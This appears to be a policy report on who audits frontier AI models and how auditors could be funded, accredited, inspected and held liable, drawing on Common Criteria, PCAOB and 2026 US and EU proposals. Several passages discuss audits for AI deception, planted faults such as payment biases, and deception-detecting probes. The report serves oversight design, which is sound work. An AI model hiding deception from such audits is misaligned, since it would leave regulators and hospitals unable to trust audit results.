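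Philanthropy lets an auditor work without the developer's money, and has paid for much of the existing work. Its main weakness is that donors cannot give an auditor a right of access, so she still needs the developer's permission. Donors can also have their own interests. The funders of AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier developers (Fortune, 2026). The first two support particular answers to the question of who should appoint auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, though the funders' interests do not make AVERI's research wrong.

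### Evaluation by governments

A government evaluator does not depend on the developer for fees or renewed contracts. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to take more control where the risks were severe, safety was hard to verify and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, particularly those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. The comparison shows who audits each industry, but does not measure which regimes work best.

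The strongest objection is that a government also has interests, and it controls the evaluator's budget and its director's job. A current example is the American evaluation centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which belongs to the Commerce Department.

In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented an executive order. In August, Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that the centre was no longer publishing its results on the manipulation of models' outputs. The centre was still evaluating models, however, and the letter quotes findings from a July evaluation of a Chinese model that the centre carried out with its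 British counterpart.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials for this claim.

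Critics fear that the White House could change or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, as it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The entire budget would pay for ten audits at $1 million each.

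The critics are worried about what might happen, and the reported arrangement does not prove that anyone has altered a finding. But a hospital or insurer cannot rely on evaluations that the government does not release, however honest they are, and outsiders cannot check whether political pressure has affected them. A director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish would make the centre more independent, whichever department it belonged to.

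### Too few auditors to assign at random

The researchers in Gujarat had more willing auditors than they needed, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Evaluation organisations also specialise. For example, SecureBio assesses biological risks and Apollo Research concentrates on deception.

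Assigning auditors at random from such a small and varied group could do harm. Suppose ten firms offer deception audits, of which three detect 80% of faults and seven detect 20%. Random assignment gives an average detection rate of 38%. That is better than the 20% that results when a developer wants a clean report and chooses a weak firm, but much worse than the 80% that results when a developer wants the truth and knows which firms are best.

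The administrator of a pool could first test the firms on planted faults and draw only from those that pass the test for the risk being audited. In the example, this would restore the 80% rate and still give the developer no say in who audits it. But if one of the three good firms consults for the developer and another has no free staff, only one firm is left to draw. The developer would then know its auditor in advance and could start courting that firm before the audit.

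Other measures would make better use of the available people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex fields, where an auditor needs a long time to learn about the client, but longer assignments also give her more time to become friendly with its staff. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, so that a recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical task without running the audit.

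Back-checks also require skilled people, preferably from outside the market. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant, so they had the necessary experience but never competed for the plants in the study. An AI firm that back-checked another would usually be a rival that could gain from finding mistakes. In a market this small, it might instead go easy on a firm that could be checking its work the next year. Government evaluators would be better placed to do the back-checks, and repeating a sample of the tests would take them far fewer staff than auditing every developer.

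## Accrediting auditors and penalising bad audits

Back-checks achieve little unless an authority can act when a repeat test shows that an audit firm invented its results. That authority needs the power to fine the firm, limit what it may audit or bar it from auditing. Accreditation is the usual way to create this power, because a body that accredits a firm can also withdraw the accreditation.

### How a laboratory becomes accredited

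Three international standards cover the main roles. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17011 for the accreditation bodies that assess both. Suppose an audit firm wants to become an accredited laboratory for testing payment bias in hospital assistants. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The firm proposes a scope, which lists the exact tests it wants the accreditation body to recognise, such as "change in rank when the insurer varies, in English text records".
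2. Assessors read its procedures for validating methods, training staff, keeping records, estimating uncertainty, protecting clients' secrets and handling complaints.
3. A lead assessor and a technical expert visit the firm. They interview staff, watch someone carry out a test and trace a few finished reports back to the raw data.
4. The firm corrects the problems they found and sends evidence that it has done so.
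5. People at the accreditation body who took no part in the visit decide whether to accredit the firm, and the body publishes the scope.
6. The body keeps checking a sample of the firm's work, at least every two years, and repeats the full assessment within five. It can reduce the scope, suspend the accreditation or withdraw it. The firm also has to take proficiency tests where suitable ones exist.

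A certifier goes through a similar process under ISO/IEC 17065. The person who decides whether to grant a certificate must not have done the testing, and the certifier's contract must allow it to withdraw the certificate. An accreditation body may not sell the services it accredits, and its counterparts in other countries periodically evaluate it.

This process can expose a firm that loses its raw data, lets untrained people run tests or uses a method it never validated. These are serious faults, because nobody can repeat a test without good records. But the assessors see only a few reports, and they mostly judge whether the firm's own validation was adequate. That works well for testing lead in water, where anyone can buy a sample with a known concentration. For a probe that detects deception, the assessors could confirm that the firm had done a validation study, but without reference models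 they couldn't tell whether it was too easy. The field is also very small, so the technical expert among the assessors would often work for a competitor or have recently worked for a developer.

An audit firm may be able to shop for an accreditation body, just as a vendor shops for a laboratory. European law prevents this by giving each country a single, non-profit accreditation body. In the United States, a firm can choose among several bodies that accredit laboratories.

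Accreditation can also discourage customers from comparing auditors. Anderson and Fuloria describe this effect in English school-leaving exams, which several companies sell. Schools choose the exams they think are easiest. Universities could favour applicants who took harder ones, but they are reluctant to prefer one brand because the government regulates all the companies. Suppose two accredited firms audit hospital assistants, one with a detection rate of 80% and the other with 55%. At the earlier 10% starting risk and 5% false alarm rate, 2.3% of the assistants the first firm passes are faulty, compared with 5% for the second. If hospitals only ask whether the auditor is accredited, the first firm gains nothing from its higher detection rate. The accreditation body could avoid this by publishing each firm's measured rates alongside the list of accredited firms.

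### Whether laboratories lose their licences

The power to withdraw a licence deters bad work only if laboratories expect someone to use it. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in products it had evaluated. They suggested that the authorities should occasionally penalise a laboratory as a warning to the others. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues still knew of no such case.

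Authorities have reason to avoid withdrawing a laboratory's licence, because doing so casts doubt on every certificate that rests on its work, including those the government's own certification body reviewed and signed. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain accepted a standard it disliked in the tachograph dispute to avoid this kind of damage. The promoters of Iceland's medical database also chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise, and it kept its licence too.

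If a licence is worth $5 million to a laboratory, the threat of losing it outweighs a $50,000 gain from shading a report only if more than one shaded report in 100 leads to withdrawal. After years without a known withdrawal, a laboratory could reasonably guess that the chance is much lower. GCHQ may have been right that quieter methods worked, but outsiders could not verify this because the authorities did not publish how often they had warned laboratories or why.

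There is still no well-known case of a Common Criteria laboratory losing its licence for missing a flaw. After the disclosure of the EUCLEAK vulnerability, German authorities announced measures for chips and certificates, but not for the laboratories that had examined them. FedRAMP, the American cloud programme, has gone as far as corrective action against an assessor, a milder penalty that lets the firm stay in business while it improves its work.

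The European Union has tried to strengthen supervision. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, began operating in February 2025 and is replacing the national schemes. Laboratories that do the more demanding evaluations need both accreditation and authorisation from a national cybersecurity authority, which can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Certification bodies that issue certificates at the higher of the scheme's two levels undergo regular peer assessment by bodies from other countries. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the authorities must identify the certificates this may affect, and can have another laboratory repeat part of the evaluation.

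That last rule should make it easier to penalise a laboratory, because the authority can separate the doubtful certificates from the sound ones. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether authorities will use these powers. Peer assessors come from countries with their own laboratories and manufacturers, so they may be lenient with each other, as rival audit firms might.

Regulators do act when a breach is easy to prove. In 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission began withdrawing recognition from several laboratories that test electronic equipment because it said the Chinese government owned or controlled them. Ownership can be checked against records, but proving that a laboratory should have found a flaw requires showing what a competent laboratory would have done.

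Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, relies on audits and has penalised an auditor for missing faults. Firefox and other browsers trust certain companies, called certificate authorities, to vouch for the identity of websites, and these companies have to pass regular audits. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on weak cryptography. Mozilla stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had failed to detect the problems.

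Mozilla was in a much better position than most relying parties. It could examine the certificates itself, it decided whose audits to accept, and other auditors were available. A hospital has none of these advantages, but a large insurer or government buyer might have them. Such a buyer could refuse reports from an AI audit firm with a bad record without waiting for a law.

### How the United States supervises financial auditors

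After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. An audit firm has to register with the board before auditing such a company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals or revoke the firm's registration.

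The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) publishes the deficiencies it finds, without naming the audited companies. In its 2024 inspections, auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms the figure was 20%. A deficient audit does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong, and inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these percentages do not describe all audits. But they give customers far more information about auditors than the Common Criteria schemes did.

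There is some evidence that auditors report more bad news when their work might be inspected. Some countries used to refuse to let the board inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with firms in countries that allowed inspections. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries that refused inspections may also have differed in other ways that affected the results.

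Critics complain that penalties have been rare. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously deficient audits by the four largest firms in the board's first 16 years, but only 18 enforcement cases against these firms or their staff. Fines rose to a record of about $35 million in 2024, but $25 million of that was a single fine on KPMG's Dutch firm, whose staff had cheated on internal training exams. As with the Chinese laboratories, the board imposed its largest penalty for misconduct that was easy to prove.

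KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees it had hired. KPMG staff could then improve the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on exams. A body supervising AI audits would be more vulnerable to such leaks, because auditors, developers and inspectors would all recruit from the same few hundred people.

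Barring an auditor is practical when its clients can find another. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers after finding failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates. Hundreds of companies had to find new auditors, but they had plenty to choose from. If only three firms can audit a frontier model for deception, a supervisor will be tempted to overlook a firm's mistakes rather than lose one of the three.

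The board's approach would need to change in two ways for AI audits. The board protects clients by leaving out their names, but with only six developers, almost any useful description of an audit would reveal which company it concerned. Financial inspectors mainly check whether the evidence in the file supports the opinion. Because a file can contain plausible numbers that no one measured, inspectors of interpretability audits would also need access to the model's weights to repeat some of the tests.

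The board is also expensive to run. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, roughly forty times that of the American AI evaluation centre, though it supervises far more auditors than an AI body would. It is funded by charges on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on fees from the audit firms it inspects. It is less well protected from politicians. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision did not get through the Senate.

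### Liability to people who relied on the audit

Patients and hospitals could also discipline auditors by suing them. A supervisor wouldn't have to detect the mistake, because the people harmed have their own reason to investigate. But courts have been cautious about allowing such suits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an accounting firm had approved, and the company turned out to be insolvent. The New York court allowed claims for fraud but refused to hold accountants liable to such lenders for ordinary negligence, because this could mean liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts now also allow negligence claims by a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the report.

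A certifier's liability can be just as unclear. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to test such products or inspect without warning, but had to act if there were signs of a problem. Germany's federal court rejected a patient's claim that year, while French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, so a patient's chance of compensation depended partly on where she sued.

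Liability can make auditors more careful, as a simple example shows. Suppose 10% of assistants are faulty, and that spending another $200,000 on an audit would raise the detection rate from 50% to 80%. The share of audits in which the firm misses a fault then falls from 5% to 2%. If each missed fault costs the firm *L* in damages, the extra work pays when

0.03 × *L* > $200,000

or when *L* is above about $6.7 million. With damages of $10 million, the firm would do the work. But if it owns only $4 million, it cannot lose more than that, so the extra work is not worth its cost. Compulsory insurance could solve this, as long as the insurer charged careless firms more.

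If a missed fault instead costs $500 million, even the careful firm has an expected loss of $10 million per audit. That is ten times its $1 million fee, so it would turn down the work. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, which have far less capital than developers or insurers, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside assessment is most valuable. An auditor might also fear that the developer would sue if an honest report lowered the developer's share price.

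An auditor who stays in the market can protect herself by hedging. If she can be held liable only for missed faults, she has a reason to flag doubtful models and fill the report with qualifications. She can also limit her claim to 500 factual questions, which few failures in actual use would contradict. Some of this caution is good, because an auditor should not claim more than she tested. But if her lawyers qualify and narrow the report until nothing could contradict it, a hospital learns little from it.

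Brundage and colleagues therefore propose targeted safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors who follow established practice, disclose faults responsibly and protect sensitive information. Auditors would not get blanket immunity, and victims should still be able to sue at least one of the developer and the auditor. Developers could offer part of this protection now by promising in their contracts not to sue auditors or cut off their access for unwelcome findings. It would be sensible to protect honest unfavourable findings more strongly than clean reports, since the main danger to the public is an auditor who passes a faulty model.

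Lawmakers also have to be careful about how a certificate affects other people's liability. When British banks used certification to blame customers for card fraud, they had less reason to prevent it. According to Anderson and Fuloria, such fraud rose by half in three years. European law presumed that a signature from a certified electronic signature device was valid, so the owner could face unlimited liability for somebody else's transaction, and hardly anyone bought these devices. If a clean audit shielded an AI developer from lawsuits, the developer, like the banks, would have less reason to prevent harm, and the patients would bear the losses from whatever the auditor missed.

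### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No major jurisdiction yet licenses auditors of frontier models as a general rule.

The EU's AI Act requires third-party audits for some high-risk uses, but not for general-purpose models as such. The code of practice for these models is voluntary, though following it helps a developer show that it complies with the Act. According to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, developers include reports from independent external evaluators in their file on each model, or explain why there are none. Under the code, evaluators should be qualified, have adequate access and work without interference. The code also allows exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. But no accreditation body decides who is qualified, so the developer is the first to judge its own evaluator.

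California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. According to the same memo, an earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this in September 2025, and New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from their bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the government gains powers to check their claims. The report also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Without one, the state has limited means of verifying what companies tell it.

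In Congress, the most detailed proposal for auditors is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026), the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. The July text has two kinds of outside check:

- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and have more than $50 million in revenue, need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor has to be competent and free of financial ties to the developer, apart from the fee, but needs no licence.
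- Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which continuously assesses whether their safeguards are adequate.

To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan of its methods, staff, subcontractors and procedure for correcting problems. A new official in the Commerce Department must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier must tell the government about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and that GAO would report every year on whether verifiers are still independent.

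The revocation rules are much tougher than anything in the Common Criteria. The official must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan is misleading, if its methods become obsolete or if the verifier loses its independence. The official must also revoke the licence if models the verifier checked turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

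This last rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it doesn't allow for how often competent ones make mistakes. Suppose 10% of models are faulty and a verifier catches 80% of the faults. It will miss a fault in 2% of its audits, which gives it a 33% chance of at least one miss in 20 audits. A verifier that catches only 20% of the faults has an 81% chance. If the official applied the rule to every miss, a third of the good firms would lose their licences within 20 audits, and the pressure to overlook mistakes would soon return. A rule based on a firm's measured rates would separate good firms from bad ones more reliably.

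The official would also need to find the failures. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, the July bill gives the regulator neither a budget nor the power to demand documents when it investigates an incident. Only about five companies would need a licensed verifier. Strict revocation rules would have little effect if nobody had the money to re-examine the verifiers' work.

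Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, describes it as one of three major proposals, none of which is law. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and are still drafting the text. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, promises "an outside set of eyes" on developers' work. Transformer reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would reduce the need to license private ones.

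Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. That would make it easier for new firms to enter a market with few auditors, but the government would have no licence to withdraw when an evaluator does bad work.

| Rule or proposal | Outside check on frontier developers | Who approves the evaluator |
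|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | External evaluation, or an explanation of why there was none | Nobody in advance |
| California's SB 53 | None required, but developers disclose what they used | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Annual audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Commerce Department, for the continuous assessment only |
| SAFE AI Act, outline | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government employs them |
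| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators | Nobody, since they need no licence |

### Who would supervise the auditors

The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed would resemble FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which answers to the SEC. Without similar oversight, an AI body would let the audited companies decide who was fit to audit them. A body that tested models itself would also need protection from its members' influence. In Rubio-Licht's article on the discussions, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other measures, including standards of measurement, ways to report failed checks to outsiders, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities.

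Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay staff more than a government agency, but a government would give final approval to its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. To avoid capture by one government or industry, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

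They also suggest that the body have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would be better than reading files. But two auditors who use the same weak probe can agree and both be wrong, so the body would also need models with known faults to measure accuracy.

The accompanying accreditation programme would have several tiers. Individuals would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as alignment or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their accredited staff and their quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics join audits and learn how to conduct them. Most of these requirements concern credentials and procedures rather than measured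 rates of detecting problems.

Since a law may take years, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audit quality in the meantime. The reviewers would report publicly at least every quarter. They could not revoke an auditor's accreditation, but they could tell people who rely on audits which reports disclosed the audit's scope, the auditor's access and any restrictions on publication.

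### Whether to accredit interpretability audits yet

Nobody knows which interpretability methods will last. An accreditation standard written in 2024 would probably have required sparse autoencoders, which many researchers then considered the most promising tool. Within two years, tests had found that autoencoders miss most rare features and that simple probes often perform just as well. The standard would still have made auditors buy the equipment, train staff and fill in the reports. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid freezing methods in place by requiring a plan to keep them up to date. But a verifier can lose its licence for departing from its approved plan in a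 way that seriously impairs its work, so a cautious firm might keep using an old method while it waits for permission to use a better one.

Accreditation also favours established firms. Their staff are the obvious choice to write the standard, and they can spread the cost of applying over more audits. With so few auditors in the field, shutting out a small research group could do more harm than letting in a mediocre firm.

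The objection that accreditation could create false confidence is harder to answer. At present, a hospital that reads an interpretability report has some reason to ask whether the method works. If the report came from an accredited laboratory, the hospital might assume that somebody had already established this, and so trust a weak audit more than it otherwise would.

An accredited market may also be unnecessary for only five or six companies. Accreditation is most useful when many testing laboratories serve many customers who cannot judge them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, points out that with so few companies, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry. But the government would need enough staff to keep up with every release. The smaller companies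 that build products on frontier models, such as the hospital's vendor, would probably still need private auditors.

Supporters of early accreditation can answer much of this by making it narrow and temporary. Instead of approving a firm for "interpretability audits", the body would accredit it for one claim, for example:

> In March 2027, this firm found 28 of 30 planted payment biases in hospital assistants with up to 70 billion parameters, and flagged none of 30 sound assistants. It had access to activations and 32 hours per model. This accreditation expires in March 2028 and does not cover deception or larger models.

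Because this accreditation specifies a result and not a method, the firm could replace its autoencoders with anything that finds as many faults, but it would have to retake the test to claim the same rates for the new method. Rules for laboratories already allow something similar, called a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory adapt its methods within limits that the accreditation body has approved. A little-known new firm could qualify by doing well on the test. Hospitals would see the limits next to the result, and outdated accreditations would expire without anyone having to prove misconduct.

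The tests would still be harder for small firms to complete. At 32 hours per model, 60 models take 1,920 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. A firm with 20 technical staff could do this for a few claims, while a firm with three would spend a third of its staff time for the year on a single claim. Automated auditing could reduce the hours, or a public fund could pay for small firms' tests.

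Some claims have no adequate test. A provider can already plant a payment bias in a hospital assistant, but nobody has a validated set of frontier models with the naturally learned, well-hidden deception that worries regulators most. An accreditation body should refuse applications for claims about this kind of deception until it has those models. Auditors could still look for deception and publish their findings, but without an accreditation mark on the report.
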